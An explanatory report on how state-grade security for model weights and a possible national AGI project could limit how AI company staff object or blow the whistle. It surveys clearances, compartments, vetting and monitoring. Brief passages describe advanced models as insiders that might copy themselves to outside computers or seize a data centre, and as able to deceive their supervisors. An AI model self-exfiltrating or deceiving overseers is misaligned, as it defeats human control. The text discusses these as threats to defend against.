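# How state-grade security and government AI projects could constrain dissent by AI staff

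## How AI staff can object today, and the four controls that could change it

Frontier AI companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, train the most capable AI models, and their employees see how a new model behaves before anyone outside does. Some security researchers and strategists want companies and governments to guard this work as closely as nuclear or intelligence secrets. Their proposals range from state-grade security inside the companies, meaning protection that should hold against the best-resourced state attackers, to a national AGI project, in which a government directs or owns the development of the most capable AI. (AGI is short for artificial general intelligence, AI that could do economically valuable work better than a human.)

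Such controls would affect staff as well as spies. They would determine who may work on a model, how much each person may learn about it, and whom that person may tell. But staff are also the people best placed to notice an unsafe decision and challenge it. Dissent here means any attempt to challenge such a decision, from an objection in a meeting to a public warning. Whistleblowing, a narrower term, means reporting danger or wrongdoing to someone able to act on it, inside or outside the organization.

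In early December 2026, the United States had no national AGI project, and no American AI company had publicly announced a security clearance requirement for all its staff. Claims about how these controls would affect dissent therefore rest on proposals, current company practice and the record of older secret programmes.

### The routes open to staff now

Most objections are first raised with a manager. Before the end of 2022, OpenAI employees were telling senior leaders that the company's security was too weak, according to a Reuters investigation that NDTV carried in late 2026. The employees argued that outsiders, including foreign governments, could get sensitive technical information fairly easily. Some concluded that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic. OpenAI says it invests heavily in security, and one of Reuters' sources said that an executive moved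 a quarter of its production engineers to security work in August 2026. Objections of this kind are easy to make but also easy to ignore. Dissent in AI companies does not always oppose secrecy, since these employees wanted tighter controls.

Staff can take objections above their managers to the board or, at some companies, a safety committee. In 2023 Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI, wrote an internal memo arguing that China could infiltrate the company and study its technology. After an outsider hacked into OpenAI that year and took details about its GPT-4 model, Aschenbrenner shared the memo with some board members, NDTV reports. How useful this route is depends on how independent the board is. William Saunders, a former OpenAI safety researcher, complained to TIME in June 2024 that chief executive Sam Altman wanted a seat on every body that might oversee him.

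An employee can also refuse an assignment or resign. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, quit in April 2024 and wrote that he had lost confidence that the company would act responsibly if it built AGI. He refused to sign the non-disparagement agreement that OpenAI asked departing staff to sign, though he believed this would cost him millions of dollars in equity. OpenAI dropped its threat to claw back equity after the news site Vox reported on it. Jan Leike, a senior safety researcher, left in May 2024 and said publicly that safety had taken second place to new products.

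Employees can test a concern by consulting outside researchers who have no stake in the company. Aschenbrenner said in a June 2024 interview that he sent a document about safety preparations to three outside researchers for comments. He says that OpenAI dismissed him for disclosing information about the company and for raising security concerns. Smith reports in *The Morning After* that OpenAI told the New York Times his exit was not the result of whistleblowing. Their unresolved dispute shows how hard it can be to distinguish asking for expert advice from leaking.

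Reports to a regulator or to Congress carry more weight, because the recipient can compel answers. Saunders testified before a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee in September 2024. The law gave AI staff little protection at the time, because, as TIME explained, American whistleblower protections apply to violations of existing rules, and few rules covered advanced AI. An employee who reported something dangerous but legal could face a claim for breach of a confidentiality agreement. California has since passed a statute that protects some AI staff who report catastrophic risks.

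The last route leads to the public, through the press or an open letter. Saunders said that his interview with TIME might cost him vested equity worth millions. He was also among the 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind who signed the "Right to Warn" letter of June 4, 2024. Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, asked the companies for four commitments:

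- to neither make nor enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risk, and not to retaliate through a critic's vested equity;
- to set up a verifiably anonymous process for taking concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent expert organization;
- to support open criticism, with trade secrets protected;
- not to retaliate against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

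Under the fourth commitment, staff would stay free to go to the public until an adequate anonymous process exists. The signatories accept that staff should then use that process first. Six of the 13 withheld their names, including all the signatories who still worked at OpenAI. Joshua Achiam, a research scientist there, objected on social media that safety work depends on colleagues trusting each other to keep confidences, and that the letter damaged that trust. His argument is serious, but it assumes that leaders act on what they hear in confidence.

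"Pacing the Frontier", published on July 28, 2026, was far larger and much less of a rebellion. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) lists Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signatories. They asked only that the US government support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to pace automated AI development, not that any company slow down now (thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes Altman as saying around the same time that the world may have to pace AI development. Because a chief executive signed the letter, it is a poor test of whether staff can defy one. Even so, 267 of the 1,134 people on the launch-day list stayed anonymous, according to the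 copy saved by akrolsmir (2026) in *Pacing the Frontier*.

The "We Will Not Be Divided" letter, also from 2026, is a better example of staff pressing their own employers. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that nearly a thousand employees urged the two companies to resist military pressure to loosen limits on the use of AI. The signatories could write the letter because they knew from public reporting what the Pentagon had asked of a rival company. If those negotiations had been secret, they would have known of much less to object to.

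### What the security is for

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, and whoever copies them can run the model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) explains why they are worth stealing. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million, on top of the data and years of research, and a thief avoids all of this. To use stolen weights, the thief needs the model's architecture, which the structure of the weights may reveal, and enough computing power to run it. RAND estimated that this computing power costs under half a cent for roughly 750 words of text. A state could therefore steal a rival's best model instead of developing its own, and run it without the developer's restrictions or monitoring.

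RAND interviewed 32 experts and catalogued 38 ways of getting at model weights. Most are technical, but several work through people, by bribery, extortion, or placing a candidate in a job. The experts disagreed a good deal about what the most capable states can do but generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk. Plans to protect weights therefore also affect the working lives of staff.

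RAND's scale has five security levels, each corresponding to a class of attacker that a system should withstand. SL1 should stop amateurs, SL2 opportunistic attacks by professional hackers, and SL3 cybercrime syndicates and insiders. SL4 is meant to stop the ordinary operations of leading state cyber agencies, and SL5 the top-priority operations of the most capable ones. *Security*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, describes the SL5 case as one in which the company is the priority target of a nation state. The levels mark points along a continuum, and even SL5 does not guarantee protection. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a 2026 attempt to turn SL5 into concrete requirements, describes a posture that "could plausibly thwart" top-priority operations by the most capable state agencies.

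Attackers can also target algorithmic insights, which are knowledge of how to build or train a better model, such as a new architecture. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the five-level approach to these insights and identifies 44 ways of stealing them. People can carry insights out of a building in their heads, and can pass some of them on in a brief conversation or pick them up from a glimpse of a screen. A company can protect weights largely by restricting who can copy certain files, but to protect insights it would have to restrict what its staff tell each other and outsiders. Those restrictions could also limit discussion of safety concerns, which staff share in the same conversations.

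### The four controls

Four controls recur in plans for state-grade security and in the practice of secret government programmes.

| Control | What it is | Who imposes it | What the person may no longer do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security clearance | A government decision that a person may receive classified information, which the government can suspend or revoke | A government, after a background investigation | Stay on classified work once the government withdraws the clearance, whatever the employer wants |
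| Compartmentalization | Dividing a project so that each person learns only what the assigned task requires | A company or a government | Read other teams' work, or ask them about it, without permission |
| Polygraph | An interview in which an examiner records bodily reactions and reads them as signs of deception | In the United States mainly government agencies; a 1988 law bars most private employers from requiring one | Decline questions about contacts or conduct without putting access at risk |
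| Classification | A legal status that makes it an offence or a breach of duty to give information to people who are not authorized | A government | Tell an uncleared colleague, an outside researcher or a journalist, even after leaving the job |

Compartmentalization is the one control of the four that a company can introduce immediately, and to some extent companies already have. OpenAI long kept most of its code in a single repository, so anyone with access could read the details of many projects unrelated to their own work. The company now says it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, NDTV reports. This clearly improves security, but engineers who could once see work across the company may no longer be able to notice when two projects are unsafe in combination.

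Clearances and classification differ in kind from anything a company imposes because the state enforces them. Kokotajlo expected to lose money by refusing to sign a private agreement with OpenAI, and the company could drop its terms once they became embarrassing. No employer can waive classification for an employee with a safety concern, and disclosing classified information can lead to prison. A clearance also gives a government official a say in whether an employee's career continues. A clearance requirement would fall hardest on foreign staff, since American clearances ordinarily require citizenship. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all employ large numbers of foreign nationals, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint.

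Proposals tend to combine controls on people with technical ones. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, has published a plan for a national sprint towards SL5. The plan's five areas of work are personnel security, hardware, software, facilities, and support across the other four.

### An arrest at OpenAI, and the hiring of ex-spies

A criminal case in San Francisco has made these plans more urgent. On September 30, 2026, OpenAI found a recording device plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. Federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at the company, about a week later, and OpenAI fired him. The company said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data, according to The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026).

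Prosecutors later alleged in court that Alfozan's computer held hundreds of audio files, including dozens of recordings of OpenAI meetings and conversations from September, and that he was in frequent contact with people affiliated with the Saudi government. Engadget's *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* (2026) reports that he denies stealing trade secrets for Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors have charged him only with illegal interception of oral communications, which carries a maximum sentence of five years, and not with stealing trade secrets or acting as a foreign agent. He pleaded not guilty on November 6. A judge has since released him on a $1 million bond, and The National's *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond* (2026) reports that a trial is expected in January.

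The allegations are untested, and even if true they don't clearly support any particular control. Perfect protection of the weights would not have helped, because the device was there to pick up conversations. Compartments might have blocked some of the internal searches that a court filing describes, in which Alfozan used a staff AI tool to look up executives' visits to Saudi Arabia, but they would not obviously have kept a microphone out of a meeting room. A citizenship rule would have excluded him, along with a great many colleagues who are not suspected of anything. A case at Google is firmer evidence that insiders steal AI secrets. In January 2026 a federal jury convicted a former Google engineer of taking thousands of pages of confidential AI material for China.

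The companies were already tightening security before the arrest. Mint describes training sessions in which OpenAI warned staff about strangers who befriend them at playgrounds, eavesdroppers in cafés and agents who offer romance. Staff learn to wipe whiteboards after meetings and not to wear the company's logo in public. The Straits Times' *Help wanted* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia have begun to advertise explicit counter-intelligence roles, mostly at $200,000 to $500,000 a year. The analytics firm Revelio Labs says such hiring is new at frontier AI companies. Paul Nakasone, a former director of the National Security Agency, has sat on OpenAI's board and its safety and security committee since June 2024. Anthropic has a former deputy director of the CIA on its national security advisory council.

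None of this amounts to a clearance regime, and a company targeted by foreign intelligence services has good reason to hire people who understand them. But a counter-intelligence officer looks for employees who collect documents outside their own work and talk to outsiders about them, and an employee preparing a safety complaint may do the same.

### Which routes, for whom, and with what in their place

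Each control affects different ways of objecting. Compartmentalization affects the earliest, an objection to a manager or a board, because employees cannot object to decisions they don't know about. Classification affects any objection made outside the company, whether to a researcher, a regulator or a reporter, or in an open letter. Staff would still be free to resign, but not to explain why in any detail. Clearances and polygraphs do not directly forbid any objection. Any effect they have on dissent would come from people's fear that criticism will count against them at the next review, which is harder to measure.

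The burden would also fall unevenly. Cleared researchers at the centre of a project would know the most about it but be the least free to speak. Uncleared colleagues at the same company could still speak but might know little worth reporting, and foreign staff might be removed from the work. Former employees, who supplied most of the named signatures on the 2024 letter, would remain bound after they left.

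Governments that run secret programmes provide staff with cleared channels, meaning people or bodies authorized to receive classified concerns, such as an inspector general or an intelligence committee of Congress. A cleared channel could replace a report to a regulator if the recipient had the technical knowledge to judge the concern and the power to act on it. An open letter seems harder to replace, because its influence depends on how many people sign it and on anyone being able to read it.

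## What proposals to protect model weights would ask of staff

The case for state-grade security starts from the claim that theft of a model's weights would defeat every other safeguard at once. Lisa Thiergart explained in her 2025 talk *Security* that thieves can strip out the safety training and that the developer then can't control who uses the model or for what. Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a cross-industry group that wants American AI companies to be able to reach Security Level 5 by 2028 or 2029.

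Proponents also want to stop models from escaping on their own. Thiergart told her audience to treat advanced models as a new kind of insider, which might try to copy itself to outside computers or take control of a data centre. She doubts that any container could hold a superintelligent system forever, but thinks strong containment would allow time to find something better. Staff who fear that a model may pursue goals its developers didn't intend therefore have good reason to want strong security.

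Technical barriers are not enough on this view, because a foreign intelligence service can work through the people who have access. RAND's 2026 report on algorithmic insights describes how a service might recruit or plant an insider. A recruiter may offer money or appeal to an employee's grievance or political cause. Extortion often starts with the recruiter persuading someone to break a rule that seems minor, then revealing that the breach was serious and threatening to report it. A service can also train its own agent to be a strong job candidate and wait for the company to make an offer.

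The experts RAND consulted about protecting technical insights saw human intelligence, meaning spying through people, as the top threat. They rated the risk from former employees as high even when the attacker is an amateur. They also worried about loyal staff who talk too freely at conferences and parties, since researchers may not realize which technical details are secret.

### Four documents and what they would restrict

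Proponents have set out the resulting measures in four main documents. The first, RAND (2024), is the source of the five-level scale. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (Nevo, Institute for Progress, 2025) proposes a government programme to make SL5 achievable. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is a preliminary draft, version 0.1. OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy security chief contributed to it but do not necessarily endorse it. RAND's 2026 report describes what it would take to protect a given insight from a given attacker, and leaves companies to decide which insights deserve that protection.

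Sella Nevo wrote the sprint plan and worked on both RAND reports, and the SL5 Standard takes its central term from RAND. Agreement among these four documents is therefore better read as the view of one school of thought than as four independent findings.

Each measure restricts machines and premises, what staff may know, or what they may say and whom they may meet. The table shows the level at which each begins on the scale in RAND's 2026 report, which runs from insight security level 1 (ISL1) to ISL5. The levels are cumulative, so staff at ISL4 would also be subject to every measure in the rows above. The laptop rule comes from the 2024 report, where it appears at the matching level for weights.

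| Level | Machines and premises | What staff may know | What staff may say, and whom they may meet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Attack detection on important devices | No new limit | Non-disclosure agreements that cover insights |
| 2 | Encrypted, centrally managed devices; weights on servers only, never on laptops | Managers share sensitive research only with people who need it | No sensitive insights by text message or personal email |
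| 3 | No personal devices or removable drives for AI research | Formal compartments with code names and access lists | A separate non-disclosure agreement for each compartment |
| 4 | Two-person access to the most sensitive insights; production networks with no internet connection; searches at the exit | A separate set of encryption keys for each compartment | Review of publications; approval of foreign travel; disclosure of relationships that could expose someone to coercion |
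| 5 | Buildings that meet the standard for top intelligence facilities | One compartment per person for the most sensitive work; government clearance or an equivalent check | No discussion outside approved areas; no remote work; tighter travel limits; possibly housing on site |

### Limits on machines and premises

Much of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* would work whether or not staff are trustworthy. Developers would keep the weights in sealed zones, called weight enclaves, inside a network with no outside connection. Hardware at the edge of each enclave would cap how much data could leave, so that nobody could send out the weights even if other defences failed. The cap would work without the company questioning or silencing employees.

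Two people would have to authorize sensitive operations on the weights, and two would have to be present in secure areas. Thiergart and her co-authors think this is especially important because private companies cannot reliably screen out sophisticated spies. Nevo likewise wants to secure every route to the weights, including those insiders use, against copying and "unilateral modification". Such rules would bind executives too. A chief executive who wanted to alter a model in secret would need a second person to agree, and that person would have a real chance to object if they could refuse without losing their job.

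Some technical limits would make it harder to find out whether a model is safe. Researchers who study a model's inner workings need direct access to the weights, so under the SL5 Standard they would have to work inside the enclaves. The standard forbids interactive coding there and requires every program to be tested and cryptographically signed before it runs. A researcher who suspected that a model was hiding something would therefore have to wait for approval before running a new experiment. Requiring approval is reasonable protection against theft, but it would let whoever controls approvals delay an awkward result.

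RAND's insights report also includes tools for tracing leaks. From ISL3 up, the company watermarks and tracks sensitive documents. At ISL4, it also puts a unique marker in each person's or team's copy of critical data and plants slightly altered versions of sensitive documents to see where they turn up. An employee who gave a regulator or reporter an internal document could lose their anonymity if the company saw the copy, though these measures forbid nothing new. One ISL4 measure could help a whistleblower. Companies would write security logs and other critical records to storage that nobody can overwrite, so a manager could not later erase the evidence of who had changed a system.

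### Limits on what staff may know

At ISL2, compartmentalization is mostly informal. Managers pass sensitive research to the people who need it, and anyone who wants to share it more widely has to justify doing so. RAND regards even this as a meaningful departure from the open culture at many AI organizations. From ISL3, the company sets formal boundaries between compartments, gives each one a code name and monitors what passes between them. The list that links code names to their contents is sensitive too, so an outsider may see a code name without learning what the project is.

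ISL4 is meant to ensure that no single insider can gather a complete set of insights. Even a systems administrator in one compartment could not open files in another. RAND's main reason is that vetting may well miss a planted agent, and compartments would still limit what that agent could access. At ISL5, staff in the most sensitive compartments would work in only one compartment or a few closely related ones. They would rarely move to another, and moving would require formal review and sometimes a cooling-off period. RAND admits that separating staff this way is especially hard in AI research, where people often need to combine ideas from several areas.

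Companies would choose the boundaries between compartments themselves. RAND's examples include separating existing capabilities from future research plans, and general advances from advances specific to potentially dangerous capabilities. A compartment for dangerous capabilities makes sense for security, because a thief could do the most harm with what it contains. But it would also mean that only a small group knew about the most worrying work, chosen by the managers whose decisions it might need to challenge.

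One of RAND's ISL4 measures would have people in highly privileged roles rotate and take compulsory holidays, so that a colleague has to do their job for a while. This is meant to catch insiders who abuse their access, but the colleague might also notice a safety problem that the person who usually does the job had come to accept.

Vetting determines who gets into a compartment. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* assigns every job one of five sensitivity levels, from SenL-1 for ordinary corporate access to SenL-5 for people with custody of the weights. These levels are separate from SL1 to SL5, which rate the security of a system. Staff at every level would complete a "Private SF-86", modelled on the long background questionnaire that the US government uses for clearances. At SenL-4 and SenL-5, the company would also interview the employee and their referees. It would repeat the screening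 every 18 months for the lowest level and every 13 months for the highest.

RAND's proposals are milder at ISL3, with background checks on new hires in relevant roles. At ISL5, RAND would restrict specific insights to people cleared by a single country and rule out routinely sharing them with foreign nationals. None of RAND's 2026 report, Nevo's plan or the SL5 Standard's personnel controls includes polygraphs, though staff might still face them if their company relied on government clearances.

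### Limits on speech, travel and contacts

Attempts to protect insights restrict speech the most, because people can pass insights on in conversation. At ISL4, RAND would have companies review papers, blog posts and social media profiles that might touch on sensitive work. Staff would need approval for international travel and could work remotely only from approved, fixed locations. They would also have to tell the insider-risk team about any relationship that could create a conflict of interest or expose them to coercion.

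ISL4 also includes a surveillance programme for staff who handle critical insights. It would combine building-entry logs, trips to high-risk places, "unusual meeting activity" and the content of communications, and flag behaviour that was unusual for that person. It would probably flag an employee who had begun to meet colleagues from other teams to compare safety concerns. The security department would then know about the meetings, even if a human reviewer quickly saw that they were harmless.

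At ISL5, staff could discuss protected insights only in approved secure areas, a restriction that explicitly covers "personal conversations in uncontrolled spaces". Housing on or beside the site might follow, partly to limit unsupervised contact with outsiders. Leopold Aschenbrenner sent a safety document to three outside researchers. If a similar document described protected insights, ISL4 would require a review before it was sent, and ISL5 would also bar the author from discussing it with those researchers over dinner.

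The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* sets such duties according to the level of the job. Staff at the two lowest levels would sign a standard non-disclosure agreement and acknowledge that the company monitors them. Those at SenL-3 and above would report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs, and those at SenL-4 and above would give notice of travel. SenL-5 adds restrictions that continue after employment ends. The scope of those restrictions matters for dissent because former employees have so far been the most willing to criticize AI companies under their own names.

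Nevo's plan contains no direct limits on speech, travel or friendships, but it proposes faster security clearances for key people in the industry so that intelligence agencies can tell them about threats. A security chief who learned of a foreign plot from a classified briefing might be unable to explain to colleagues or the public why the company's defences were inadequate.

### Where companies would need the government

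RAND thinks companies can manage the first three levels by themselves. ISL1 and ISL2 are close to good industry practice, and ISL3 resembles what defence contractors already do. ISL4 and ISL5 would change how a company works, and some of their measures might be impossible without government help. Vetting staff and hardening buildings are the clearest examples of such measures, because both can take years and may depend on official clearance or accreditation.

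The SL5 Standard is an attempt to vet staff as thoroughly as possible without the state. Its SenL-5 status substitutes for a government clearance, and the company would run the checks using sources lawfully available to a private employer. Thiergart and her co-authors concede that such vetting is inherently limited. They suggest that companies may need government help through classified contracts, information sharing or new legislation.

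Staff who dislike the idea of officials investigating them have clear reasons to prefer a status that the company controls. Such a status avoids the citizenship rule, and losing it would not in itself involve a government. But the company would then judge both a safety complaint and the trustworthiness of the person making it. Government vetting would move part of that power to officials who have less to gain from a product launch, but it would also give the state a say in who may work on AI.

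Nevo wants the government involved from the start. He argues that companies bear only part of the harm when someone steals or sabotages a model, and that a company that spends heavily on security when its rivals don't may fall behind them. Under his plan, two agencies, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for counter-intelligence and vetting, would develop a screening process for AI staff with sensitive access. This might require exceptions to employment law, for which he cites nuclear power rules as a precedent. He does not specify which protections staff would lose.

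The same plan proposes SL5 data centres that the government owns and runs in partnership with companies, much like the Department of Energy's national laboratories. They would cost tens of billions of dollars, and only vetted people needed to run them could enter. Private companies could go on developing the models, so this falls well short of a national AGI project, but it would let the government decide who may physically reach the machines.

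The SL5 Task Force wants companies to prepare the slow parts of SL5, such as buildings and hardware, early enough that they could switch to it within six months of deciding to. A researcher who joined under today's loose rules might therefore have six months to decide whether to accept much stricter ones.

### Provisions for dissent and whistleblowing

RAND's insights report explicitly recommends protecting whistleblowers. From ISL2, companies should have policies that let staff report security concerns, "including insider abuses", without fear of reprisal. Since the levels are cumulative, this protection should still apply at ISL5. The report lists it among the measures against insider threats, which makes sense because an employee who can admit a mistake without being ruined is much harder to blackmail.

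The protection is narrow. An employee who thinks that a model is too dangerous to release may not have a "security concern" in RAND's sense, and the measure does not mention safety or name any recipient outside the company. At the stricter levels, ISL4 introduces monitoring of communications without exempting messages to a whistleblowing channel, and ISL5 bans discussion outside secure areas without an exception for talking to a lawyer or a regulator. A company could add these exceptions without weakening its defences much, but RAND's list does not include them.

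The personnel controls in the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* do not mention whistleblowing or any right to object. They leave detailed rules on vetting and monitoring to a companion document, the SenL Framework. The standard does require an insider-threat programme that brings together security, legal and human resources staff, and that can suspend a person's access when signs of risk appear. It reproduces, word for word, general guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. According to that guidance, some insider crimes often come after a pattern of "disgruntled behavior" and conflict with colleagues, so personnel records can help investigators decide whom to watch.

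This should worry anyone who expects to disagree with management, because very few people who quarrel with their colleagues go on to steal anything, even if many thieves do quarrel first. The institute's guidance acknowledges that using personnel records raises privacy concerns and calls for lawyers to take part. But neither the guidance nor the standard's additions explain how a security team can distinguish a resentful employee from a principled one.

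Nevo's plan does not mention dissent or whistleblowing. Its closest provision is a set of clear procedures for AI staff to contact government agencies when they notice suspicious activity or receive threats. Nevo proposes these procedures for dealing with spies, but a similar contact point could one day take safety complaints as well.

RAND's 2024 report puts disgruntled employees in the same broad class of possible attackers as criminal hackers and terrorists. The class is based on what it takes to stop them, and RAND points out how varied it is. Still, it shows that security specialists look for possible attackers among staff. The 20 experts who contributed to RAND's 2026 workshop study included four security engineers, four security leaders and three specialists in human intelligence attacks, but only one in AI research and one in AI safety. They argued at length about the harm strict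 measures could do to productivity, collaboration and company culture, but the study's account of their disagreements does not mention harm to internal criticism.

Several of the measures would restrict the conversations through which staff raise complaints, so a company that adopted them as written would have to work out the exceptions itself. None of this is evidence of hostility to dissent, since the documents are about theft and a security specialist might reasonably expect employment law to deal with complaints.

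### How far the measures could leave speech alone

Proponents can fairly reply that many of their measures do not affect anyone's speech. Of the ten families of controls in the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, only personnel security and programme management are mainly about staff. The rest deal with areas such as networks, chips, suppliers and buildings. A data cap works the same way whether or not an employee approves of the company's plans, and the more a company can rely on such barriers, the less it needs to know about its employees' opinions and friends.

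RAND's two scales also allow a company to protect weights more heavily than insights. In RAND's example, a company aims for level 4 on weights and stays at level 2 on insights. The insight rules would require discretion and some need-to-know sharing, but no travel approvals or publication review, and they would include protection for whistleblowers. This is the most promising combination in the four documents for preventing theft of the weights while keeping staff free to argue. It would not satisfy the SL5 Standard, whose critical assets also include any research and software that could help an adversary build comparable models.

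Leading proponents are wary of copying government secrecy. In *Security*, Thiergart said that American clearances are too slow for the AI industry, and that the extreme compartmentalization typical of secret programmes would reduce productivity too much. She also said that companies depend on foreign technical staff whom they cannot replace, and that engineers would refuse to move to a remote desert site. Her objections are practical and have little to do with dissent, but accepting them would rule out some of the measures that threaten it most.

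The SL5 Standard also lists personnel vetting first among its major open questions, and it invites evidence that might change its requirements. Admitting this uncertainty makes the draft easier to amend. But the uncertainty is about whether private vetting is strong enough for SL5, and the alternative it raises is more government involvement. It does not address whether vetting could go too far or how it might affect an employee's willingness to object.

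## The case for a national AGI project behind clearances

Some strategists doubt that companies could hold off a determined state, and they want the government to direct AGI development. Leopold Aschenbrenner made this case in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in June 2024, soon after he left OpenAI. That November, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on China, put a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI first among the key recommendations in its *2024 Report to Congress*. In *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris (2025) examined how a government-backed project to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, might work and how it might fail. Harris and Harris, of the firm Gladstone AI, interviewed more than 100 specialists, including AI researchers, former special forces operators and constitutional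 lawyers.

### Why security might need a state

Aschenbrenner expects China to put billions of dollars and thousands of people into stealing American AI once its leaders understand what AGI would be worth. In the chapter of *Situational Awareness* on locking down the labs, he cites an unnamed security expert who thought that even after a private crash programme, China could probably still steal the weights if it made them its top priority. The expert thought that getting the chance of theft below ten per cent would require something close to a government project.

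Unlike a company, a government can threaten leakers with prison and guard a data centre like a military base. Harris and Harris add that it can strike back. The intelligence and special forces specialists they interviewed insisted that physical defences alone would not be enough, and that a project would need a team to hunt for hostile agents and operate against them. A former operator told them that an attack costing under $20,000 could destroy a key component of a large data centre. The site's security chief thought repairs would take at least six months. Gladstone redacted the method in the published version, so readers cannot check the claim.

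The argument is convincing on prosecution, secret intelligence and physical attack, but weaker on vetting. Harris and Harris themselves think the government's process for Top Secret clearances is too slow and ignores useful evidence. They think good private firms could do background checks better and faster. Aschenbrenner admits that the government's security record is imperfect, and his list of successful espionage includes the theft of 22 million security clearance files from the US government. He also praises quantitative trading firms, which keep secrets that an employee could give away in an hour's conversation. He thinks AI companies could copy these firms' security well enough to resist ordinary industrial espionage, though not a full effort by a state.

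Aschenbrenner argues that better security would give the United States more time to make AI safe. With a lead of a year or two, he says, it could spend an extra six months checking that a superintelligent system was under control, but with a lead of only a month or two it would have no room to stop. This is the best reason for a worried employee to support the project, because a request for delay is much easier to grant when a rival is not about to catch up. But the project's leaders would still have to grant it. The Commission asked Congress to fund "racing to and acquiring" AGI, and leaders who took that as their mission might use a secure lead to go faster.

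### Elected officials in place of a chief executive

The other half of the case is about who should command superintelligence. In *IV. The Project*, a later chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner compares it to nuclear weapons and argues that no private chief executive should control it, because one who did might be able to overthrow the US government. Courts, laws, elections and officers who refuse illegal orders have long restrained the American state, but the special governance structures of AI companies, he writes, collapsed the first time anyone tested them. He apparently means OpenAI, whose board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and took him back within days.

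Some company staff share his low opinion of private oversight. A former OpenAI researcher told Harris and Harris that the new board's function was "to pretend to oversee the company", though some current employees disagreed. During a lab tour, a researcher took Jeremie Harris aside and asked him to recommend that the government nationalize frontier AI research. So some staff who object to how companies make decisions see government control as the remedy.

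Aschenbrenner observes in a footnote that a chief executive planning a coup would not need employees to cooperate, because AI would already be doing most of their work. The same would be true of a general or a president, which weakens his argument. Officers who refuse illegal orders are a check on power only while those orders need people to carry them out, so a government project that automated its own research would lose part of the protection he relies on.

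Harris and Harris are less confident than Aschenbrenner that existing institutions would cope. They write that the constitution's checks were not built for power on this scale, and that a political appointee who happened to oversee the project might become more powerful than any leader in history. Security makes the problem worse because only a small group can know enough to make major decisions. They also fear that advanced AI could persuade or deceive the people supervising it. They propose building new checks before they are needed, and requiring separate leaders for strategy, security and control of the AI to all approve major decisions. Their position is more credible than Aschenbrenner's, but it means that the accountable chain of command does not yet exist.

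Elected officials also have to know what the project is doing. Aschenbrenner points out that the Manhattan Project was kept secret from Congress and even the Vice President, and he suggests that the Senate should confirm the new project's key officials. The specialists Harris and Harris consulted all agreed that a superintelligence project would use too much power to hide from China. American voters would presumably also know that it existed, but they would not know whether its researchers thought it was safe.

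### What staff would accept, and who would be left out

Aschenbrenner would move a core team of a few hundred researchers to a secure site, where they would work in a SCIF, a sealed facility where officials handle the most sensitive intelligence. *Situational Awareness* lists the conditions: security clearances, "extreme" vetting, regular integrity testing, constant monitoring, and rigid barriers between teams. Integrity testing might include polygraphs, though Aschenbrenner does not use the word.

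He also expects "substantially reduced freedoms to leave" without saying whether he means leaving the site, the country or the job. A travel restriction would be a burden, but a limit on resigning would constrain dissent more, because it would remove one of the few protests an employee can make without permission.

Many people would lose access without having done anything wrong. Aschenbrenner estimates that thousands of employees across the companies can see the most important secrets, while only dozens at any one company need the details of a given breakthrough. He does not propose a citizenship rule, and he wants Britain and other allies to join, which might let some foreign researchers in.

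Harris and Harris are more specific about who would face suspicion. A senior researcher told them that well over half the researchers at frontier companies were born abroad, and that a fairly high share of employees are Chinese nationals. They report that China's security service pressures people, including some American citizens of Chinese origin, through relatives still in China, sometimes by restricting the relatives' healthcare or travel. Investigators would therefore ask where an employee's family lives and check the answers against travel records. Staff would hand over their personal phones and laptops for review, and the project would monitor their communications. Harris and Harris call some of these measures privacy-violating.

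They would still allow some foreigners, and would expand Limited Access Authorization, a scheme that helps the national laboratories hire from abroad. They also acknowledge how much Chinese researchers have contributed to American AI. It is less clear what should happen to researchers who fail the vetting, because Gladstone redacted part of that recommendation.

One proposal Harris and Harris did publish would weaken the position of anyone who disagreed with management. They want an executive order that lets companies dismiss people based on background checks without facing wrongful termination lawsuits. That makes sense if a company has good grounds to suspect an employee of spying. But an employee who failed a check shortly after making a safety complaint might need such a lawsuit to show that the check was a pretext.

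The Commission asks Congress for multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies, and for a "DX Rating", a priority status that would put the project's orders ahead of others at suppliers. Its recommendation contains no rules for staff. Michael Kuiken, a commissioner, told Axios (2025) that the work would have to be done through contracts and that the Commission had largely left the details to the executive branch. Congress could therefore approve the project before anyone had decided who would need a clearance or what they would give up for it.

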